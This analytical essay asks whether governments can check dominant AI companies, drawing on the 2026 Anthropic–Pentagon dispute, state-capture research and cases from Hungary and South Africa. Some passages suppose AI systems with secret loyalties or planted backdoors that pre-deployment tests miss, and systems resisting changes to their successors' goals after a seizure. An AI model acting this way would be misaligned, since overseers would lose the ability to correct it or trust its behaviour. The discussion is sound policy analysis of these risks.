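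In February 2026, American officials turned against Anthropic, an AI company whose model, Claude, defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

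On February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had "many other vendors." He gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Departments that relied on them, including Hegseth's, got six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. His department then issued the formal designation under powers that Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Several agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared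 losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its written case for calling the company a danger was four pages long. The day after signing off on the designation, the department had told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

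The appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation made under the second law, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain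 risk.

Lin's ruling was still in effect after the appeal, but it covered only one of the two designations. This helps explain why a senior official insisted in early September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

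The government's supporters see an elected administration resisting a company that wanted a say in military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier the military can't do without creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic warns in its petition, as summarized in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what will count as a risk.

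On either account, the government could seriously threaten one of the three leading AI companies at a few days' notice, and a judge restrained it, not the company's importance. The government's position was strong mainly because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A state can depend heavily on AI companies as a group and still do without any one of them.

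### Blacklisted and still wanted

The government soon wanted Anthropic's Mythos model. In April Amodei held what Anthropic called constructive talks at the White House about working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. In May the government's lawyers defended its blacklisting of Anthropic in court while officials tried to work out how to adopt the model (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In June agencies' technology leaders were still waiting for clear directions on how to get it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026).

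So a modest lead in one skill was enough to make a supposed security threat attractive again. If Mythos had been a year ahead of everything else at defending the country's networks, the Pentagon might have found it very hard to maintain the blacklist.

But the White House also showed that it could control who else used the model. In mid-June it barred foreign nationals from using Mythos, and Anthropic said it would disable Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, for all customers, according to *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI* (Day, 2026). Two weeks later the government let some American companies use Mythos, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) attributes the original block to national security concerns.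 By mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new OpenAI models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

These limits are better evidence of a working check than the blacklist is. They restricted two leading companies at once, so officials weren't simply playing one supplier off against another. They also affected a company's choice of customers, its most important commercial decision. And officials could impose them without understanding how Mythos worked or having a replacement for it.

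### Stopping a company and directing it

The power to stop a company differs from the power to direct it, which requires making the company do what the government wants and knowing that it has done so. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both. The supply chain label would stop agencies and contractors from using Claude, while the Defense Production Act would have compelled Anthropic to provide Claude on the government's terms. He chose the label, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions on Claude's use.

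| Case | What the authorities stopped | Who ran things afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1868 | The shogun's rule | Men from the rival domains |
| Yukos, from 2003 | Khodorkovsky's control of the company | Rosneft, in the main oil fields |
| Ant Group, 2020 | The share sale | Ant, under closer supervision |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Some agencies' use of Claude, until a court stepped in, and wider access to Mythos | Anthropic |

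In the first two reversals, new people took charge because they already knew how to govern a domain or pump oil. Regulators stopped Ant's share sale in a day but took more than two years to reorganize its business.

A company's ability to direct a government through an AI model depends partly on its technical control over the model. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off a copy of Claude once it is running on the military's systems. Musk could refuse Starlink coverage during a war because Starlink is a live service, but Anthropic couldn't have withdrawn Claude in the same way. Its two restrictions were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing.

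A government can't undo a model's training so easily. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and the agency needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem. A copy that isn't updated also falls behind as better models come out, so the government eventually has to accept a new one from the same company.

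A senior official first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would fail. She was judging one company on specific evidence, none of which showed sabotage. But such tests might well miss a secret loyalty like Agent-5's, because it would affect the model's behavior only when it mattered.

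### Could Washington usefully seize an AI laboratory?

Directing a company would be harder still if AI systems did most of its research. If officials took over such a company and told its AI systems to build the next model to serve the government, they would need to check that the systems had done so. AI companies themselves find it difficult to verify what their systems are doing. The company would also have had years to prepare for a seizure, perhaps by training its systems to keep their original values. The systems might resist changes to their successors' goals even if nobody had asked them to.

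Officials could pressure the company's employees, few of whom would want to fight the government, and frightened executives might hand over whatever it asked for. This works if the employees can still change the systems' goals, but by then they may not be able to. Officials could also have the AI researchers build a new model to military specifications and test it in hundreds of thousands of simulated battles. The tests would measure how well the model fought, but they would be much less useful for predicting whom it would obey in a situation the testers hadn't thought of, especially if the AI researchers had sabotaged the work. Officials would do better to have another company's AI inspect everything, provided it wasn't much less capable.

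Washington's most direct check would be to close the laboratory. If the company's leaders admitted that their systems didn't obey American law, officials could shut down the data centers, by force if necessary. The president couldn't lawfully do this alone just because he disliked the company, but the president, Congress and the courts acting together probably could. Much of the research might be lost, and a more compliant company would eventually build a similar system.

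This seems right about the government's power to stop the laboratory, but it doesn't address the doubts about whether the government could direct it. A government that could only shut the laboratory down would have to be willing to lose what the laboratory produced. Officials who believed they were in a close race with China might prefer an AI whose loyalty they doubted to no AI at all. They would also have to discover the problem in time. And if the army and the electricity grid already ran on the same data centers as the laboratory, closing them would do some of the damage that officials were trying to prevent.

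### What the check depends on

A surviving government is likely to remain a real check on a dominant company while most of these conditions hold:

- Other suppliers, or copies on the government's own machines, can do the essential work until a replacement is ready. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.
- Police and soldiers, including automated ones, obey the legal chain of command even when the developer objects.
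- Officials get some of their information from outside the company and have staff who can judge it.
- The executives and data centers are somewhere the state can reach them.
- Several offices can act independently, so that controlling the president doesn't also mean controlling prosecutors and judges.

These conditions would probably not fail together. The government could quietly lose its skills and independent information over a few years while its laws and courts stayed the same. It would then lose the power to direct the company well before it lost the power to stop it. A department could test its dependence by switching its supplier off for a day and seeing what broke. In early March 2026, several days after the president had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services was telling its staff to work out what depended on it.

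### Cotra's two rules

Cotra's first rule would require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would give governments and competitors the same AI as the leading company. A company then couldn't secretly build weapons with a system nobody else had seen.

The White House did nearly the opposite with Mythos, because a model that finds security flaws is also useful to criminals. A narrower rule might require companies to give their internal models to the government and a few approved testers. Even the full rule would leave all customers buying from one supplier, and it wouldn't make them equal to the company. If the company kept 90 percent of its computing power for itself, it would have nine times as much AI labor as all its customers combined, using the same model.

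Cotra's second rule is that models obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. If it worked, it would do more than the first rule, because an automated police force would enforce court rulings even against its own developer. A company that had captured the legislature could still change the law, but it would have to do so through public votes.

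The Anthropic dispute shows that "obey the law" is an incomplete instruction for a model. The Pentagon had asked to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and a model trained only to obey the law might have gone along with surveillance that Anthropic thought lawmakers had failed to anticipate. For much of 2026 it was also unclear whether blacklisting Anthropic was lawful, and a model in a government office would have needed a rule for what to do while judges disagreed.

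Both rules require an outside body to verify that companies comply. Checking whether a company sells its internal models mostly requires inspecting its computers and records. Checking whom a model would obey in a crisis is much harder, and Kastner's scenario depends on nobody being able to do it. The inspectors would also have to start work before one company pulled far ahead, while the government could still shut out a company that refused inspection and manage without it.

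## Which political regimes are most exposed

The American government could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers at home, and it could shut foreigners out of Mythos because Anthropic's staff were within its reach. Few other governments could have done either. How easy they would be to capture also depends on how many people a company would have to win over and on what those people could do to the company if they refused.

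### How many people have to agree

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues describe governments by the sizes of two groups instead of by labels such as "democracy." The selectorate (S) is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a presidential election with two candidates, the winning coalition is about half the voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be millions of party members, while the winning coalition is a few hundred generals, officials and party bosses.

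Suppose a leader has $1 billion to reward her supporters. If she needs 500 of them, she can give each $2 million. If she needs 20 million, she can give each only $50, so she does better to build hospitals that benefit everyone. Members of a small coalition also have good reason to stay loyal. If a challenger replaced the leader, a member's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition would be roughly W/S, the number of places divided by the number of people who could fill them. With 500 places and 5 million people, that is one in 10,000.

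Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith later applied this selectorate theory to foreign aid, which they treated as payment for policy concessions. A leader who gives foreigners something her own people dislike has to compensate her coalition, and this costs less when the coalition is small. A company could therefore buy a policy cheaply from a leader with a small coalition. But it would have trouble turning her supporters against her, because each would be risking $2 million. If the theory is right, a company would probably try to buy such a ruler rather than replace her.

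However, a ruler might not keep her side of a bargain with a company. Rulers who need few supporters often control the police and the army directly, and they can turn on a company that annoys them, as happened to Mikhail Khodorkovsky's Yukos and to Ant Group. The number of supporters a ruler needs suggests how much a company would have to offer for a favor, but it doesn't show how long the company could rely on that favor.

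A country's exposure also depends on how many offices can block a change in policy. Political scientists call these offices veto points. Suppose four offices must approve a law, and a company has an independent 50 percent chance of winning over each of them. The company has about a 6 percent chance of getting a law it wants, but about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one office to block a law it dislikes. Veto points therefore protect a country from a company that wants new powers, but they help a company that just wants the government to leave it alone. They protect the country much less if one person appoints and can dismiss all the officeholders.

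### What firms reported in 1999

The best data on where private firms capture the state come from a 1999 survey that Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann analyzed. Interviewers met the owners or managers of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries, usually 125 to 150 per country. They asked whether private payments to officials had significantly affected the firm by influencing parliament, the executive, criminal courts, civil courts, the central bank or political parties. In a 2001 article for the IMF, Hellman and Kaufmann calculated a capture index for each country by averaging the share of firms that said yes across these six institutions.

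Capture was worst in countries that had reformed partway. They had privatized companies and freed markets but were much slower to build the institutions markets need, and they tended to have concentrated political power. RFE/RL reported that the World Bank named Azerbaijan, Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan and Moldova among the worst offenders. Capture was lower in the most reformed countries, such as Hungary and Poland, but also in two of the least reformed, Belarus and Uzbekistan.

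Belarus and Uzbekistan had so little private business in 1999 that hardly anyone was in a position to capture the state, so their low scores don't show that dictatorships resist capture. A foreign AI company that sold its systems to a government like theirs would be the kind of powerful private firm they lacked then.

Among countries at the same stage of economic reform, capture was much lower where people had more civil liberties. Hellman and colleagues estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce capture by 15 to 30 percentage points. The IMF article's comparison leaves out countries that Freedom House, which rates political freedom around the world, considered "not free." It therefore suggests that partly free countries are more exposed than free ones, but it doesn't show how exposed dictatorships are. Causation also runs both ways, because firms that profit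 from a weak state block the reforms that would strengthen it.

In countries where capture was common, the firms that practiced it grew more than twice as fast as others, and Hellman and Kaufmann report that they were over five times as likely to say their property rights had become more secure. Other firms did badly, and business as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones. Hellman and colleagues put the loss at about ten percentage points of growth over three years. In low-capture countries, firms gained little from paying to shape the law.

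Later research on bribery found a similar pattern. Fisman, Guriev and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption and Firm Growth*, studied almost 88,000 firms in 141 economies and found that firms that paid no bribes tended to grow more slowly than firms that paid them. Honest firms in highly corrupt countries accounted for this result. But the study covers informal payments in general, not only those meant to change the rules.

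The captors in the 1999 survey were often new firms trying to compete with large companies that had inherited their influence from communist times. In high-capture countries, foreign investors with a local partner and a local headquarters were almost twice as likely as domestic firms to engage in capture. An AI company that entered such a country through a well-connected local partner would be following those investors' example.

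Hellman and Kaufmann warned against using the index to rank individual countries. A result of 30 percent from 125 firms has a margin of error of about 8 points. The index also counts only private payments, not legal influence.

### Hungary's public contracts

Hungary did well in the 1999 survey but looks much worse in a later study of its government contracts. In *From corruption to state capture*, Fazekas and Tóth analyzed more than 53,000 contracts from 2009 to 2012, worth over €11 billion. They had no direct evidence of bribery, so they looked for signs that officials had restricted competition. For example, giving bidders five days or fewer to respond, instead of more than 20, made it about 21 percent more likely that only one would bid. They combined these signs into an index of corruption risk from 0 to 1.

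Fazekas and Tóth distinguish state capture from widespread corruption. If risky contracts are scattered at random, some officials are probably dishonest, but if the contracts cluster around the same public bodies and suppliers, a group may have taken control of those bodies. A count of risky contracts doesn't show whether they cluster, so Fazekas and Tóth mapped which public bodies did business with which suppliers.

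Fazekas and Tóth compared 16 months under a Socialist-led government with 19 months under its successor, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz government. They classed about 60 percent of organizations as partly or fully captured in both periods. After the change of government, the high-risk organizations became relatively more central in the network. This fits accounts of Orbán centralizing decisions on contracts and dividing major projects among a few close associates. But the government was also reorganizing the public administration at the time, and Fazekas and Tóth make no claim about what caused the shift.

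The 60 percent figure is weaker than it sounds. In the first period, the organizations classed as partly captured had an average risk score of 0.30, only slightly above the 0.27 of the "clean" organizations and below the overall average of 0.33. Fully captured organizations stood out much more clearly, with an average of 0.55.

The contracts also don't show who had captured whom. Transparency International Hungary (2023) wrote that the prime minister had the "final say" in most cases. Fierascu argues that theories of state capture focus too much on business as the captor and can't explain Hungary, where politicians were the captors. An AI company in a country like this might win contracts easily but still find it very hard to control the leader who awards them.

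### Governments that don't need their taxpayers

A government's sources of income also affect whom it has to please. The rulers of oil states, the best-known examples of what political scientists call rentier states, depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that such governments can also use their income to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would similarly have less reason to educate its citizens and less to lose by restricting their rights.

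For this to happen, taxes on AI profits would have to replace taxes on people's earnings. The United States is a long way from that. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue, while the corporate income tax supplied about 11 percent, from all industries. If revenue from income and payroll taxes fell by half, corporate tax revenue would have to rise almost fivefold to fill the gap. The government could tax spending instead, but it would still need people to have money to spend.

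A single company would gain much leverage only if a few companies paid most of the new taxes. Ireland already has a mild version of this problem. In 2023 corporation tax provided about a quarter of its tax revenue, and ten groups of companies paid about half of that. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The Irish government took the unusual step of joining Apple in fighting the order, and lost in 2024. Its motive was broader than pleasing Apple, since it wanted other multinationals to trust its tax system.

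But rents don't always favor companies. Saudi Arabia gradually bought out the American owners of its oil company, Aramco, and its rulers have controlled the money ever since. Citizens who lose influence over their government may therefore lose it to the ruler rather than to a company. Rents don't always weaken citizens either. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

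### Four kinds of state

| Type of state | Likely channel | Strongest defense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large democracy that hosts AI companies | Steering sympathetic officials and blocking new rules | Independent courts, changes of government and rival suppliers | The 2026 dispute over testing AI models in the United States |
| Dictatorship with a strong party | Supplying systems that the leaders rely on for information and security | Force and party control over companies | Ant Group in China |
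| Hybrid regime with elections but weak courts | Deals with the ruler's circle | Elections that the ruler can still lose | Public contracts in Hungary |
| Small state that buys foreign AI | Supplying services the state can't replace | Several suppliers and cooperation with other small states | A "sovereign" data center in the United Arab Emirates |

Large democracies are more exposed to capture than their low levels of bribery suggest. Hellman and Kaufmann describe a 2004 survey of firms in 104 countries that counted legal as well as illegal forms of undue influence. Capture was low in Scandinavia but much higher in the United States, and rich countries generally had far more capture than ordinary bribery. Elections offer some protection. In the post-communist countries, economic reform was faster where governments changed often, which suggests that turnover made it harder for those who profited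 from half-finished reforms to protect their gains.

A strong ruling party can put its own people inside a company. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. AI could weaken this control if the party comes to depend on systems it can't check. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. A dictator who replaced them with machines would have fewer soldiers to fear, but he would have to trust whoever built the machines. If the builder had secretly made the machines loyal to itself, there would be no independent court or free press to help expose it.

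In hybrid regimes, outside money can strengthen either the group capturing the state or those resisting it. The European Union can withhold funds from a member government that undermines its country's courts. But Fazekas and Tóth warn that large amounts of EU money probably strengthen a captor group by giving it more to extract.

### Buying sovereignty from a foreign company

Small states usually can't build their own leading models, and even Britain relies mostly on foreign ones. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies now sell "sovereign" data centers, cloud services and language models to governments worried about this dependence. The paper raises the concern that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means.

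Sovereignty can mean several things, and a state can have some without the others. Yew and colleagues distinguish control over what crosses a country's borders, effective authority inside them, freedom from outside interference, and recognition by other states. A cloud service that keeps data in the country helps with the first, but it does little for the others if a foreign company still chooses which models run on it and when to replace them.

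Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025, shows how a country can have AI on its own soil and still depend on foreigners. OpenAI presented the planned one-gigawatt cluster of data centers in Abu Dhabi as part of a program to help countries build sovereign AI. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, were to operate it, using advanced chips that need US government approval for export. The UAE is unusual among small states because it is very rich and MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, so each side has some influence over the other.

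Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI to the concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that oil companies needed something the host country had, while AI companies are selling something the country lacks. This probably leaves the buyer in a weaker position than the oil states had. Those states eventually took over their oil fields and went on pumping, but a government that seized a data center might soon be left with outdated chips and no new models.

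The oil comparison also suggests that a small state may have more to fear from the company's home government than from the company itself. Iran nationalized its British-run oil industry in 1951, and two years later British and American intelligence helped overthrow its prime minister. In June 2026, the White House, not Anthropic, decided that foreigners could no longer use Mythos. A small state that depends on an American AI company might come under Washington's influence through that company.

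Small states can improve their position by acting together. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda presented an AI playbook on behalf of the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. The playbook encourages them to pool their demand and talent. Small states can also build models for needs that the largest companies neglect. Yew and colleagues mention SEA-LION, a Singaporean model praised for handling Indonesian languages better than leading commercial models. Such a model helps a government serve its citizens in their own language, but it doesn't replace a frontier model for defending the government's computer networks.

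### Evidence and guesswork

Direct evidence supports only one part of a ranking of these states. In the post-communist countries of 1999, private firms captured partly free, half-reformed states more often than freer, more fully reformed ones. It is reasonable to expect that hybrid regimes would likewise be more exposed to capture by AI companies than large democracies. But the 2004 survey is a reason for caution, because an AI company would probably rely on legal influence.

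One can only guess how exposed dictatorships are. Challenging a ruling party would be dangerous for a company, but if the company did gain control, hardly anyone could take that control away. Small states are probably the most dependent on foreign AI, but there is no comparable evidence on how often their suppliers decide policy for them.

An ambitious company would have the most to gain from controlling the government of the country where it has its headquarters and laboratories, because that government can nationalize them and arrest the company's executives. The company might therefore start there, even if that government were the hardest to capture and a small state could offer low taxes, cheap electricity and a friendly regulator.

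## How capture could be recognized

When a small country's energy minister approves a data center on generous terms, the company behind it may control her, or she may think the deal is good for the country. She would sign the same agreement and give the same speech in either case. To tell the difference, an investigator has to find out what she would have done if the company had wanted something else, which she may not know herself.

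### Three things to prove

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who faulted Stigler's followers for assuming that whoever gained from a policy had arranged it, also set out a standard of proof for regulatory capture. It suits larger claims about a state too. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

- a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
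- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry that aimed at this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive isn't enough to prove capture. If neighbors hear a father and son argue bitterly a few days before the father is murdered, the police should question the son, but no court should convict him on the argument alone.

Even famous evidence of capture can fail this test. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it only proves that one man with a stake in the outcome expected them to. Carpenter and Moss think the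 Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to a proven American case, but even there they find the airlines' action and intent hard to prove.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a demanding test will miss some real capture, because they think false accusations are far more common. That is reasonable for ordinary regulation, but it would be riskier if a company had AI advisers in government that were secretly loyal to it, because they would leave little evidence of intent.

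Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Suppose a testing program costs $2 billion a year and would prevent $10 billion in damage. If the industry weakens it so that it prevents only $5 billion, the public still gains $3 billion, and the capture is weak. If the program prevents only $1 billion, the public would be better off without it, and the capture is strong. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

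This scale measures harm rather than control. A company could dictate every detail of a program and still count as a weak captor if the program did some good. Someone asking who rules a country therefore needs a separate measure of effective control, as the good schools in some of India's princely states suggest.

Industries can also use capture to weaken or remove rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In such cases, abolishing a captured regulation would give the industry what it wanted. Critics of the Trump administration's AI policy allege roughly this kind of capture.

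### Applying the test to the 2026 order

The June 2026 executive order on testing AI models is a useful case because journalists obtained the version Trump refused to sign in May.

**The public interest.** Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that early government access to powerful models would let officials find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them, and that this is worth some delay. They admit that a lab that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, and that reviewers might struggle to keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months. They write that "reasonable minds can differ" on the whole question. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests judging the public interest by the laws Congress has passed, but Congress had passed no law on testing these models. This part of the test is met because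 Frazier and Rozenshtein's account of the public interest is defensible, though someone who cares more about speed would reject it.

The government's window for examining a model fell from 90 days to 30, and CyberScoop judged that the new order considerably weakened provisions the industry had opposed. But the change was smaller than it looked, because the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, which some coverage treated as a concession, was already in the May draft. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote it from that draft in identical words.

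The May draft's window ended at a model's wider release, according to Gizmodo, while the signed order's ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners. If those partners then used the model for two months before the public could, the whole process would still take 90 days.

A larger shift may have come earlier. At the start of May, officials were considering a formal government review of all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that by May 8 the draft did not require government approval. That was almost two weeks before the phone calls that supposedly stopped the order. This part of the test is met for the shorter window, but it is unclear how much policy changed overall.

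The order does not meet the requirement of action and intent. Sacks did call Trump, but Sacks is an investor and former official, and two leading AI companies supported the draft he opposed. Musk and Meta deny that their side's calls came before Trump's decision.

The evidence of company action is better for the testing framework that followed. The order directed agencies to design it "with AI developers." Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. Semafor reported on August 4 that these companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if officials revised the draft after the companies reviewed it.

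According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which customers can use but not download. Another Fortune (2026) article reports that some people who work with open models feared customers would now prefer "government-approved" closed ones. That preference could benefit the three companies that submitted edits. But the framework would also limit employees' access to their own company's model during the review, which a company would be unlikely to request. No published evidence shows who proposed either provision.

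A few documents could settle most of this:

- timed records of the calls on May 20 and 21, with notes of what each caller asked for;
- every draft of the order from late April to June 2, with the author of each change;
- the three companies' edits, alongside the framework as it stood before and after;
- messages inside the companies about what they hoped the edits would achieve.

If officials left out open models after a company asked them to, that would be strong evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, provided the exclusion also harmed the public. If the draft already left them out, the company's edits can't have caused the exclusion. The framework is unpublished but not classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

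In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic U.S. senators asked the administration on August 3 to identify its standards for restricting models, its legal authority, and the responsible agencies and officials. They also asked how it records the changes it tells companies to make to their models. They didn't ask what changes companies wanted in the framework.

### What proof took in South Africa

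Investigators in South Africa did get such documents, but only after several years. Before then, the public had reasons to suspect the Gupta family. In 2013 a plane carrying guests to a Gupta wedding landed at an air force base. DW's *How the Guptas 'captured' South Africa* (2016) reports that three of President Zuma's children had worked for companies then associated with the family. In December 2015 Zuma dismissed a respected finance minister and appointed a little-known member of parliament, whom he had to replace within days. But a president can have rich friends and make a bad appointment without being captured, and the Guptas denied any wrongdoing.

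In March 2016, the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, provided more direct evidence when he said that the Guptas had offered him the minister's job. Thuli Madonsela, who as Public Protector investigated official misconduct, was soon looking into complaints about the family's role in appointing ministers and directors of state companies. Even with her legal powers, she reached cautious conclusions in *State of Capture* (Public Protector, 2016). Nicolson (2016), in *State of Capture report*, notes that her report is full of statements that laws "may" have been broken. Her main remedy was a judicial inquiry, which Zuma challenged unsuccessfully in court.

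In mid-2017, journalists began publishing stories from a huge collection of leaked emails from the Guptas' businesses. In one email, a Gupta brother received a politician's résumé several weeks before Zuma made that politician minister of mineral resources. Like Huntington's letters to Colton, the emails were convincing partly because their writers hadn't expected outsiders to read them.

Zuma finally appointed Judge Raymond Zondo to lead the inquiry in January 2018. The governing party, the African National Congress (ANC), forced Zuma out a month later, and hearings began that August, according to Malay Mail (2022). The commission issued 3,171 summonses, heard more than 300 witnesses and received about 1.7 million pages of documents, according to Holden (2023). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the evidence implicated some 1,438 people and that the inquiry cost more than 1 billion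 rand, or about $66 million. That is less than 2 percent of the 57 billion rand that Holden says the state spent on Gupta-related contracts.

In January 2022 Zondo concluded that state capture "has been established," as TechCentral reported. He found that officials had abused public procurement and that pliable people had been appointed to oversee it. The final volume of his report came out that June, more than five years after Madonsela's.

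Early on, outsiders could see the friendships, the appointments and many of the contracts, but not the job offers, emails or bank transfers that connected them. Zondo found that the ANC had failed to act meaningfully on public warning signs for at least five years, according to TechCentral, so better detection alone wouldn't have stopped the Guptas.

The proof also depended on institutions that the captors didn't control. According to The Conversation, leading figures in the affair tried to vilify the journalists, researchers and nonprofits who exposed them, but couldn't silence them. If the Guptas had also controlled the courts, the press and the Public Protector, their capture would have been more complete and much harder to prove. So a lack of proof is most reassuring in countries where investigators are free to look for it.

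### Whose preferences become policy

Researchers can also look for influence without waiting for a leak. In a 2014 article, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American federal policy, asked between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and scored the positions of powerful interest groups.

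Policies that the median group favored were more likely to pass, but the group's views made almost no difference once Gilens and Page controlled for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. The government adopted about 18 percent of proposed changes when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45 percent when four in five did.

Other political scientists used the same data to question this result. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that the rich got their way on 53 percent of those. Omar Bashir argued that the statistical model tends to underestimate ordinary citizens' influence because their preferences are so similar to those of the affluent. Gilens and Page had already accepted that ordinary people often get what they want, but thought this happened mainly when the affluent wanted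 it too.

This method would be even less conclusive for a single AI company. Surveys cover only the questions somebody thought to ask, so they miss non-decisions such as Gary's long silence about smoke. If a company had shaped public opinion, voters would also look powerful in the data.

Share prices, which the Geithner study used, can miss capture for a different reason. They move when investors learn something new. If everyone expected a company to get its way whoever became Treasury secretary, the appointment wouldn't affect its shares, so the shares of the company with the most secure hold on the government might not react. This method also couldn't be applied directly to OpenAI or Anthropic when Trump called off the signing in May 2026, because neither had publicly traded shares.

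### Why one sign proves little

Observers without leaked emails or a long series of decisions have to rely on signs that are suggestive at best.

| Channel | Observable sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering officials | A regulation repeats a company's wording | The company understood the technology and suggested a clear definition |
| Steering officials | Briefings no longer include options that would hurt the supplier | Officials had already tried those options and found them unworkable |
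| Essential services | An agency keeps renewing a contract without inviting other bids | No other product does the job |
| Essential services | A regulator drops a case after the supplier mentions a possible loss of service | The case was weak, and the warning was accurate |
| Public dependence | Thousands of users send legislators the same complaint through the company's app | They like the product and don't want to lose it |
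| Public dependence | Politicians of every party stop criticizing the company | It fixed what they were complaining about |

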